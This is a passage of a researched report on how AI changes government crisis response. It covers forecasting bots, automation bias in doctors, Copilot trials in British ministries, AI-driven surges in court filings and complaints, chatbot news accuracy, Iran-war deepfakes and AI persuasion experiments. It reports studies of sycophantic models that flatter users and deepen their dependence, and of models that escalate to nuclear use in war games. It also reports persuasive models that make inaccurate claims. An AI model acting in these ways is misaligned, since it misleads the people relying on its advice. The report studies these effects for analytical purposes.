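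Now suppose that Kennedy would order a strike 80% of the time if the missiles were ready and 20% of the time if they were not. War would then follow 36% of strikes and 14% of quarantines, a gap of 22 percentage points. A forecaster who gave Kennedy those two figures would be perfectly accurate, but would make choosing a strike appear to add more than twice as much risk of war as it really does. Part of the gap arises because Kennedy tends to strike when the situation is already dangerous. Pearl and Bareinboim's do(*x*) is meant to remove this kind of error, and a record of accurate forecasts does not show that a forecaster can remove it.

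One remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for every combination of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but manageable for an AI system. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but he knows of no studies of how well it works. Nobody can rerun the real world to test it, so the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

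An intelligence explosion would be particularly hard for these systems to forecast. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sound in most years, but top forecasters, human and machine, have repeatedly underestimated AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September. So AI forecasts might be least reliable about the cause of the crises, while still being good on elections or oil prices.

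Harford has a different worry, that leaders who only read forecasts miss what they would learn from making them. An exercise that brings experts and decision-makers together makes them think through what they would do. A president who receives only a probability doesn't get that practice, and may need it if the forecast is wrong.

### How people use AI advice

Experiments on AI advice have mostly studied doctors, students and online volunteers, and few have studied leaders. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as ordinary reference material. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors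 into the recommendations for three of the cases.

The doctors with sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The trial was small, and because every doctor had the same time limit, it can't show whether a shorter limit would have made things worse. But the doctors were trained and knew that AI makes mistakes, and a minister with twenty decisions to make in a day might have no more time for each than the twelve minutes or so they had per case.

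A person who has the final say over AI advice won't necessarily accept the good advice and reject the bad. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved choosing between options. People improved the result where they were better than the AI, but tended to make it worse where the AI was better, presumably because they overruled it at the wrong times. If this applies to governments, giving a person the final say could become less useful as AI advice improves, though there would still be reasons to do it, such as having someone voters can hold responsible.

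Flattery makes it harder for people to notice bad advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The paper also describes two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI model. Those who got a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again.

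These were private quarrels, and a quarrel between governments involves many more people. Still, the result is worrying because the outcomes of July 1914 and the missile crisis both depended partly on whether leaders could see the other side's position. It also suggests that picking the AI adviser they find most helpful would not be a good way for leaders to choose.

Another danger is that several advisers may use the same model. Suppose three departments each give bad advice one time in ten. All three will be wrong together one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they all repeat one model's answer, and the president will then see three departments in agreement. Using models from different companies would only partly help. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models and found that on one set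 of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

Wilson's results also give little support to the idea that a crowd of AI advisers would correct itself. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the best ten, probably mostly because the extra bots were weaker. So a government would have to choose its AI advisers and could not just add more.

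### Language models in simulated crises

In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios about international crises with the help of experts and asked seven language models what a state should do. The models differed considerably, with Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommending more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Models also tended to recommend more forceful action when the state was the United States or Britain than when it was China or Russia. A foreign ministry that bought one of these models would therefore get advice shaped by that model's tendencies, perhaps without anyone having chosen them.

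In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever gave way or withdrew, even when losing badly, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end, but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

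That last result resembles what historians fear about people under time pressure, though the cause must be different, since nobody has shown that a model feels anything like stress. A model may reason that the losing side has nothing to gain by waiting once the end is near. Kennedy and Khrushchev also faced a kind of deadline in October 1962, as the missile sites in Cuba neared completion, but both made concessions.

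There are good reasons not to read Payne's 95% as a forecast. The scenarios included no voters or families who would die, and much of the models' training text about nuclear crises is strategy and fiction, in which escalation is common. The models also played the leader, whereas an adviser still has to persuade someone. All the models in both studies are older than the best ones of December 2026. The differences between models are probably a more lasting finding than any single rate, because they show that the advice depends on which system a government uses. Officials could run such tests before buying a system.

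### The strike on Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

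In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an internal Pentagon review said flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and an over-reliance on AI had all contributed to the strike on an Iranian school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats this account, but its headline goes further than the officials did. Newsweek adds that the military had ignored warnings. Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

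The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, and the most important facts are still not public: whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only processed a target that people had already listed, how long anyone spent checking it, and whether the person who approved the strike knew how old the images were. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

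Outdated information can cause deadly mistakes even without AI. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because CIA officers had misidentified the building, and the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. If the Minab images were also out of date, people working more slowly and without AI might have hit the school too.

Speed could still have mattered by leaving less time to notice the problem, but people were not necessarily too slow to check the targets. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would have taken about 167 hours, which a large military could cover with 21 people working eight hours each. According to Erfan, the Pentagon had instead gutted the office responsible for protecting civilians. If the officials' account is right, the failure came partly from a decision to increase the number of targets without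 adding people to check them.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, examined Maven's early use in Somalia. Civilian harm rose when the military introduced AI into targeting there, and Shabibi found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The rise alone can't show that AI was the cause, since a military may adopt new tools while expanding a campaign. But it is evidence against the assumption that more processing power will make decisions more careful.

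### Would trusted advice have helped against Covid-19?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024 that governments would have responded much better to Covid-19 with AI advice they could trust.

The pandemic is a good example for this argument because some of the best options were available early. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020, and Moderna and its government partners settled the design of their vaccine two days later. American regulators authorised it on December 18, after 340 days of trials, manufacturing and review. In January, a capable AI adviser might have pressed for mass testing, for factories to start production before the trials ended, and for trials that deliberately infected volunteers to get results sooner. Human experts proposed all of these at some point in 2020, but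 leaders had trouble knowing which experts to believe. An adviser with a long public record of accurate forecasts would have made it easier to decide whom to trust.

One objection to Shulman's argument is that leaders often choose advisers for loyalty and may ignore what they don't want to hear. In *Rage* (2020), the journalist Bob Woodward reports that the national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, warned President Trump on January 28 that the coronavirus would be the biggest national security threat of his presidency. In a recorded interview on March 19, Trump told Woodward that he had wanted to play the danger down to avoid creating a panic. O'Brien's warning did not lead to the response that Shulman has in mind.

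This example weakens Shulman's argument less than it seems to. In late January, Trump was getting conflicting assessments, since American health officials were still telling the public that the immediate risk was low. He did restrict travel from China three days after O'Brien's warning. Better advice might have settled the disagreement sooner, but it would have been less useful in March, when Trump's stated concern was how the public would react.

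In Jost's account, some leaders accept worse advice because they fear disloyal officials. AI could also ease that fear, because an AI adviser can't resign in protest or run for office. Such a leader might accept a warning from an AI that he would not let a foreign minister deliver.

But the same leader would also control the adviser. A president who dislikes a model's warnings can switch to a different model, or tell the first one to be more supportive, without anyone else knowing. Replacing a secretary of defence is harder because the Senate must confirm a successor and the change attracts bad press.

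## How does AI change what government offices can handle?

Leaders see only a small part of a government's work, most of which goes to offices that decide claims, answer complaints, inspect companies and review court papers. AI helps these offices handle each case faster, but it also helps the public send them more cases. Handling cases faster therefore doesn't show that an office has more capacity to deal with a crisis.

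### Minutes saved in British ministries

In the last three months of 2024, 20,000 British government employees tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into email, word processing and other office software. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, based on a survey in which 7,115 of them estimated their own savings by choosing a range of minutes. That is about 6% of the working day if it lasts seven and a half hours. Even if officials spent all of that time on more of the same work, their capacity would grow by a factor *k* of only about 1.06, whereas events in the compressed century speed up by a factor of ten.

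The Department for Business and Trade, one of the participating ministries, studied its own 1,000 licences more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). Staff kept a diary for a week, noting how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators then counted time against Copilot if staff threw away its output or did the task only because they had the tool. This correction cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 and turned a 1.5-hour saving on generating images into a half-hour loss. The saving on drafting documents withstood the correction best, at 1.3 hours per task.

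The evaluators also watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and marked the results without knowing who had used it:

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
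| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are too few for any of these numbers to be reliable, but the slides show how a time saving can mislead. If a colleague has to correct them, the work has only shifted from one person to another.

The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved made the department more productive, though it collected little data on this. Colleagues without Copilot noticed no improvement in users' productivity, and some users spent the saved time on training or a lunchtime walk. Microsoft's records show an average of 72 Copilot actions per user over 63 working days, just over one a day, which is hard to reconcile with a saving of 26 minutes every day. Keen users may have been more likely to answer the larger survey.

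The best British evidence from 2026 is a Department for Work and Pensions study (DWP, 2026) that compared 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 similar employees who did not have it. After adjusting for grade, type of job, attitudes to AI and other differences, the study estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. This seems to be an average across eight routine tasks, because the saving on searching for information alone was 26 minutes. It therefore isn't directly comparable with the earlier total. The comparison group makes the result more convincing, but staff still estimated their own times, and licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues. Of the users who saved time, 89% said they had put some of it into other work. Jobcentre staff, who deal with claimants, did not take part.

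Government programmers reported saving more time, 56 minutes a day, in a trial of coding assistants described by Markson (2025) in *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*. All of these tools are old by the standards of December 2026. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days. The British trials are therefore a poor guide to what an office could do with AI that handles whole cases.

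### When faster work means earlier decisions

A case may spend most of its time in an office waiting. Suppose a decision takes 18 days, officials work on it for only one of them, and AI halves that work. If the case spent the other 17 days waiting for a reply from another ministry or for a legal notice period to end, the decision comes half a day sooner, an improvement of under 3%. If it was waiting for a busy official, faster work on other cases also shortens the wait, and the improvement could be much larger.

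*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) measured how long two oversight offices in Brazil's Federal District took to process a case. Staff took a 20-hour course and used free versions of commercial AI tools. According to the official case system, the average processing time in the health department's office fell by 18.2% in 2024, from 17.9 days to about 14.7. In the economic development department's office, it fell by 50% in 2025.

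These figures are more useful than estimates of minutes saved, because they record when offices finished their cases. But Gomes devised the method, taught the course, managed both units and signed the report on the first one. The health office's result is also a comparison with the previous year, so a lighter caseload or other management changes could explain part of it.

An average can hide a lack of spare capacity, as it does for the same office. In August 2023, before the AI course, another section sent it a batch of disciplinary cases that were about to pass their legal time limit. The office issued 69 rulings that month, 17% of its total for the year, and lost none of the cases, but only because several people worked overtime and on days off. An office like this can get through one emergency, but it might not have enough staff to handle a second in the same month.

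Controlled studies support the view that AI helps officials most when they have to search long documents. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), 66 law students reviewed default judgments, in which a court rules for one side because the other has not responded. The AI assistant checked each legal requirement and quoted the passages it relied on so that the reviewer could verify them. Students who used it were 6% more accurate on the average requirement. On requirements that needed a lot of searching, it cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. The students had more time than court staff usually get, so the benefit could be greater in a busy court, although experienced staff might need less help. A randomised trial with 143 employees of Ireland's central bank, reported in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), also found that AI could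 improve performance significantly, but only on some tasks.

### More lawsuits, complaints and requests

The best-measured rise in incoming work is in American federal courts, where people can sue without a lawyer. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million civil filings, excluding those by prisoners. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the average number of cases brought by people without lawyers rose 54.7%, from 4,152 a quarter to 6,423. Civil filings as a whole rose only 2.9%.

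Each case also brings more paperwork. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, counted docket entries, which record each motion, response and order. Before AI, a case without a lawyer averaged 16.9 entries in its first 180 days. In the spring of 2025, the average was 23.3. Because there were also more cases, total entries per court rose by 158%.

Yet the courts did not slow down. About the same share of these cases ended within 180 days, so courts were closing roughly twice as many in that time as before. Cases with lawyers did not take noticeably longer either. Judges and clerks may have had some spare capacity, or they may have given each case less attention. Court records can't show which happened, and only the second would be a sign of overload.

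It is also unclear how much of the rise AI caused. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to growing household debt and to cuts in federal enforcement, which left people to bring their own cases. It also questions Shah and Levy's use of software to detect AI-written text. The software flagged 18% of a sample of complaints in early 2026. It gave only one false alarm in 800 checks on complaints from before the AI period, so false alarms probably don't explain the result. But someone who used AI to write a complaint might have sued anyway. There is stronger evidence that AI has added to the paperwork within each case. Docket entries also rose by about 23% in cases with lawyers, and hardship among people who can't afford a lawyer doesn't easily explain that increase.

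AI may make documents look better without strengthening the case. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more legal authorities, but that courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of similar complaints without those signs. Courts still have to check the extra citations.

Complaints bodies report similar pressure, but the evidence that AI is the cause is weaker. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54% from 2,264. The office believes part of the rise came from AI tools suggesting the Ombudsman to people who asked for help. Its inquiries rose by only 19%. Australia's financial complaints authority received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, 23% more than a year earlier, according to Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints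 system*. The authority says some AI-written complaints use legal arguments that don't apply.

In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) oversees the law that lets people request government records. The ICO reports in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) that public bodies are receiving more requests written with AI, that the requests are more complex, and that some misquote the law. Requests to government departments and agencies have reached record highs (Markson, *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*, 2026). Hospitals are receiving AI-generated complaint letters that can run to dozens of pages and include invented information (HSJ, *Trusts see surge in AI-generated complaints*). Neither the ICO nor the hospitals give a count of AI-written letters, so it is unknown how much of the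 extra work is due to AI. A count would also understate the work if each letter takes longer to answer.

The extra work could easily outweigh the savings. If an office had the European Ombudsman's 54% rise in complaints and saved the 6% of working time reported in the first British trial, it would still need about 45% more staff time. This rough calculation assumes that every complaint takes as much work as it used to, and it combines figures from two very different institutions.

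### How a conference limited its intake

Outside government, submissions to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have roughly doubled. The previous two editions each drew about 800, according to the program committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition had 1,665.

The committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules for 2027 limit each author to five submissions, make the submissions and their authors' names public, and require a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions doubled despite these rules. The video requirement is clever because AI can't as easily supply an author who understands the paper, but watching the videos adds to reviewers' work.

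ICLR, a large machine learning conference, has limited authors to 20 papers each for 2027, or one if they have never published at a major conference in the field. Reviewers can use AI too, and Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, expects it to make reviewing faster and better. But he notes that papers written almost entirely by AI, and good enough for major conferences, are becoming more common. Better filters won't solve the whole problem, because many of the extra papers may deserve a careful reading.

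Governments have less freedom to turn work away. Federal courts generally can't refuse to hear cases, and only Congress can create more permanent federal judgeships. Limiting how many complaints each person can file would also do little, because Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI drafting came disproportionately from first-time filers. The courts' extra work seems to come largely from many people with one grievance each, and some of those grievances are sound. An office that made complaining harder would reduce its workload, but it might also miss real problems.

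### Why offices adopt AI slowly

Officials have taken up AI much faster than the organisations they work for. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries in March 2025. In Britain, 55% had used generative AI at work, up from 22% in 2023, but only 36% said their organisation had adopted AI. In the EU countries, 65% had used it and 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. The workers came from an online survey panel, so they were probably more at ease with technology than their colleagues, but use has probably grown since the survey.

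A worker acting alone can use a chatbot to draft emails, the most common use in the survey, but can't redesign how an office decides cases. Four-fifths of users said AI made them more productive, but only 29% said it had raised expectations of them. If managers don't ask for more, the office may never use the time saved to handle more work.

Money and procurement are one obstacle. The Brazilian offices used free tools because they had no budget for paid ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove such obstacles before an intelligence explosion begins.

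Secrecy is harder to deal with, because the rules often protect someone. Brazilian law barred the health office from exposing its disciplinary files to outside systems, so Gomes had to design the work around tools that never received protected data. Staff at Britain's business ministry had a secure tool, but some were unsure what they could put into it. One admitted to being "more hesitant to use it than I should have been". A crisis would probably make this worse, since the most urgent papers are often the most secret.

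Gomes considers training the main barrier. More than half of those surveyed by Esnaashari and colleagues said there was not enough guidance on AI. The Department for Business and Trade found that people who had taught themselves for at least two hours were more satisfied with Copilot, while most amounts of formal training made no significant difference. Enthusiasts may have spent longer teaching themselves, but the formal sessions were also often too general to help people with their own jobs, whereas the Brazilian course tied each AI function to a document that staff had to produce.

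Legal duties also add work. The ICO's *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence* explains that, under British law, people can request information that officials have generated with AI for their work. An office that uses AI to write more may then have more to search when it receives a request. Officials also remain responsible for what they sign. Most people interviewed in the pensions ministry routinely checked Copilot's output, and a few doubted that it had saved them any time once they counted the checking.

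### Regulators and the companies they oversee

An office's slow adoption of AI matters more when the people it oversees are adopting it quickly, and AI companies are the extreme case. While officials were using chatbots for email, Anthropic was handing a growing share of its research to AI. Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence came in. The trading pause in May 2010 worked this way.

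Making officials more capable would only partly close the gap, because they also need information from companies. Companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues say that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover this use or don't specify what companies must report. A regulator with excellent AI could analyse a company's data in minutes, but only if the law requires the company to hand it over. Chan and colleagues recommend standard reports to governments and outside auditors, and public funding for independent measurement.

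British officials' use of AI rose from 22% to 55% in under two years, which suggests that people in government can change their habits quickly. Laws, contracts and job descriptions take longer to change, and a regulator depends on all of them.

### A Cabinet committee on AI

Governments can also respond by changing who deals with a problem. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister's Office, 2026). A Cabinet committee is a group of ministers who can make decisions for the whole government.

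Such a committee can stop several ministries from duplicating work on the same question, or from each leaving it to the others, but it doesn't process cases any faster. If ministers also share what their departments know, the committee would resemble the integrated systems that Jost found less prone to miscalculation. It is also quick to set up. Britain still has no dedicated AI law, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

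The disadvantage is that the committee needs the prime minister's time, which AI can't increase. If it only handles questions that ministries can't settle themselves, it might save him some work. If officials send it every difficult question about AI, decisions could be delayed, and other business might drop off his agenda as it did at the National Security Council. The committee is only days old, so there is no record yet to show which is happening.

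### Losing the people who can work without AI

AI could also leave an office weaker than before if the tools fail. Suppose that 100 officials each decide one case a day, and that AI lets each of them decide three. To save money, the government keeps only 40 of them. The office now decides 120 cases a day, 20% more than before. If the AI stops working, the office can decide only 40 a day, 60% fewer than it did originally, and perhaps even fewer if the remaining officials are out of practice.

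There is little direct evidence on this. In the Government Digital Service survey, 63% of users thought they would be less productive without Copilot, but that was a guess about losing a tool they had used for three months at most. Some users in the pensions ministry said they no longer needed to ask colleagues for help as often. That saves time for them and their colleagues, but new staff may learn less from experienced ones. Chan and colleagues similarly worry that people at AI companies who do less of the research could lose the expertise they need to spot and fix problems.

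Governments can also lose experienced people for reasons unrelated to AI. Georgetown Law cites an estimate that the US Justice Department's Civil Rights Division has lost 70% of its attorneys. Those who remain would have to work more than three times as fast to handle the same number of cases, a far larger gain than any of the British trials found.

A failure is most dangerous during a crisis, as with the failures of the military network Wimmex. An office could prepare by keeping more staff than it needs on a normal day and having them decide some cases without AI. Both would use some of the time AI saves, so an office under pressure to cut costs may be tempted to drop them.

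## How does AI change news and public pressure during a crisis?

Governments sometimes learn of a crisis from the news, and the public nearly always does. News media count as responders because they bring problems to leaders' attention, create deadlines by reporting that a government has yet to act, and carry instructions such as evacuation orders to the public. Social media now do much of this too. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) cites research that found four uses of social media in a crisis: citizens coordinate with one another, authorities address the public, citizens' reports reach the authorities, and institutions inform each other.

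### What the old findings assumed about news

Kennedy could deliberate for almost a week in October 1962 partly because the public did not know about the missiles. The New York Times had worked out part of the story by October 21 but held it back at his request. For more than two weeks in July 1914, Austria-Hungary's ministers kept the other side from learning that they planned an ultimatum. If AI ends such secrecy on the first day of a crisis, evidence about leaders who could argue in private may not apply.

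Guttieri and colleagues found that American officials reasoned in more complex ways in private than in public. This finding, too, applies only where officials have a private setting. News coverage also affected the displaced topics that Snyder describes. A problem that dropped off the National Security Council's agenda could return if a newspaper took it up, so the harm from dropping it depended partly on whether reporters were busy with the same crisis as the president. George's findings about fear and exhaustion depend much less on how news travels.

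Commercial satellites now photograph military sites, which makes it harder, though not impossible, for governments to keep a crisis secret for a week. During the 2026 Iran war, satellite companies restricted their images of the Middle East, according to the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes*.

### How many people get news from AI

Most people still don't get their news from a chatbot. The Reuters Institute's annual *Digital News Report* (2026) is based on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that across those markets, 54% used social media and video networks for news, 52% television and 51% news organisations' own websites and apps.

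The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, but only 1% of people called AI their main source. Use was higher among the youngest adults (17%) and people who follow the news most closely (18%). These groups are probably also the most likely to write to a politician or join a protest, so chatbots may affect public pressure more than one would expect from the 10% figure.

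About a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a source is reliable. Across 27 markets, 9% of people used chatbots for news, but only 4%, fewer than half of those users, said they always or often clicked through to the source.

### How accurately chatbots report current events

Recent tests of how AI chatbots handle news give very different impressions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the best-designed, and its testing finished six days before the Iran war began. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters assess whole answers for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Forum AI tested chatbots before the American midterm elections, and News Times reported the results in *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).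 NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

| Test | Date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | Published October 2025 | Four assistants, 18 countries, 14 languages | 45% of answers had a significant problem, most often with sources |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | Six chatbots, 2,100 multiple-choice questions from the same day's BBC news | 88% correct, from 69% for the worst chatbot to 96% for the best |
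| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | Four chatbots, over 3,100 questions | Nearly 36% of answers about elections had a factual error |
| NPR | July 2026 | Six chatbots, 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods | About three-quarters of answers debunked the falsehood |

The results differ partly because the tests count different things. A long answer can get the main fact right and still contain an error or credit a claim to the wrong newspaper. Multiple-choice questions also raise the chatbots' scores. When Suzgun and colleagues asked one day's questions without offering possible answers, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. They chose the BBC because search tools index it well, so chatbots would probably do worse on a local newspaper.

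More than 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot found the wrong source or no useful one. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, where accuracy was 79%, and they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. This would matter if a crisis began in a small Indian town, because the first accurate reports would probably be local and in Hindi.

Chatbots were much less reliable when a question contained a small false detail, as a frightened person's question might. Accuracy ranged from 19% to 70%, and the model most often misled accepted the invented detail 64% of the time. The chatbots in NPR's test did far better, although half of its questions also took a falsehood for granted. One likely reason is that NewsGuard had already investigated the falsehoods NPR used, whereas Suzgun and colleagues invented theirs. Separate research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich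 and others supports this explanation. In that research, models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Chatbots are therefore likely to be least reliable in the first hours of a crisis, before anyone has checked the rumours.

### AI-made images in the Iran war

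The Iran war produced far more AI-made material than earlier conflicts. The Decoder's *AI generated war footage is going viral* reports that the New York Times identified more than 110 different fake images and videos in the first two weeks, including some of explosions in Tel Aviv that never happened. BBC Verify found that AI-made videos and satellite images used to make false or misleading claims had received hundreds of millions of views. The Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted one of these images, which supposedly showed a destroyed American radar in Qatar, and the post received almost a million views.

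News organisations and governments did not reliably filter out this material. Der Spiegel and other German outlets published AI-made images that reached them through an Iranian agency network, according to The Decoder. The Israeli prime minister's official account posted a real video of Benjamin Netanyahu with an AI-made soundtrack in Farsi, a language he does not speak (Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*). In mid-March, fakes were still spreading on X despite new rules against them (Arab News' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026)).

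People also rejected real images. After the strike on the school in Minab, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, and some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad immediately called it AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how investigators later confirmed that the photograph was authentic. Researchers use the term *liar's dividend* for the way convincing fakes make it easier to dismiss genuine evidence.

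Such denials are older than AI. In October 1962 the American ambassador to the UN, Adlai Stevenson, showed the Security Council photographs of the missile sites in Cuba. His Soviet counterpart refused to look, recalling a misleading photograph that Stevenson had shown at the UN the year before. In 2026, critics of the Minab pictures could cast doubt on them without citing an earlier deception, just by saying that the lighting looked too good.

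### Views, beliefs and decisions

A count of views doesn't show how many people believed a fake. One person may account for several views, and some viewers will have recognised the fake or shared it to mock it. Hany Farid, an expert on digital forgery, said of the war fakes that "people believe it and they're amplifying it" (ABC 17 News), but this is his impression and not a measurement.

The White House claimed two billion impressions for its social media posts about the war, some of which mixed real strikes with clips from films and video games. In a Reuters-Ipsos poll, nearly 60% of Americans disapproved of the war (IBTimes UK's *AI Pro-Trump Propaganda Is Generating Billions of Impressions*). The large audience did not produce majority support, but the videos may still have had some effect, since disapproval might have been higher without them.

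There is better evidence that fakes affect the people who check claims. Sam Dubberley, who runs digital investigations at Human Rights Watch, told the Reuters Institute that fakes had not changed his team's methods but had slowed its work. Investigators who preserve evidence for future trials must now also show that an image is not synthetic. None of these accounts documents a fake that changed a government's decision in the war. This could have happened without becoming public, since few officials would admit it.

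### How persuasive AI can be

Experiments can measure changes in belief directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set, in which 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements on a scale of 0 to 100. Across the experiments, the statements covered 707 issues. Some participants then talked, for nine minutes on average, to one of 19 language models told to argue for a particular position. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

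The average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, while telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. But the same instruction made some models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given it, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation,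 of which 30% (between six and seven) were inaccurate. On average, they made 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

The false claims do not seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A government could therefore use AI to argue honestly for patience during a crisis without becoming much less persuasive, although it would have to check many claims first.

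Participants were paid, and most of the issues were ordinary British policy questions. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political conversations with AI. A crisis might make people more willing, because they would be looking for information, but it might also make them impatient. If opposing governments or parties all used persuasive AI, some of the effects would cancel out.

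### Whether AI can correct false beliefs

AI can produce relevant facts quickly, which also makes it useful for correcting mistakes. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to an AI system reduced people's belief in false claims but did not give them a lasting ability to spot new ones, so they would need the AI's help again with the next rumour. This dependence is a weakness when crises overlap and new rumours arrive constantly, and it is worse if the network fails and people can't reach the AI.

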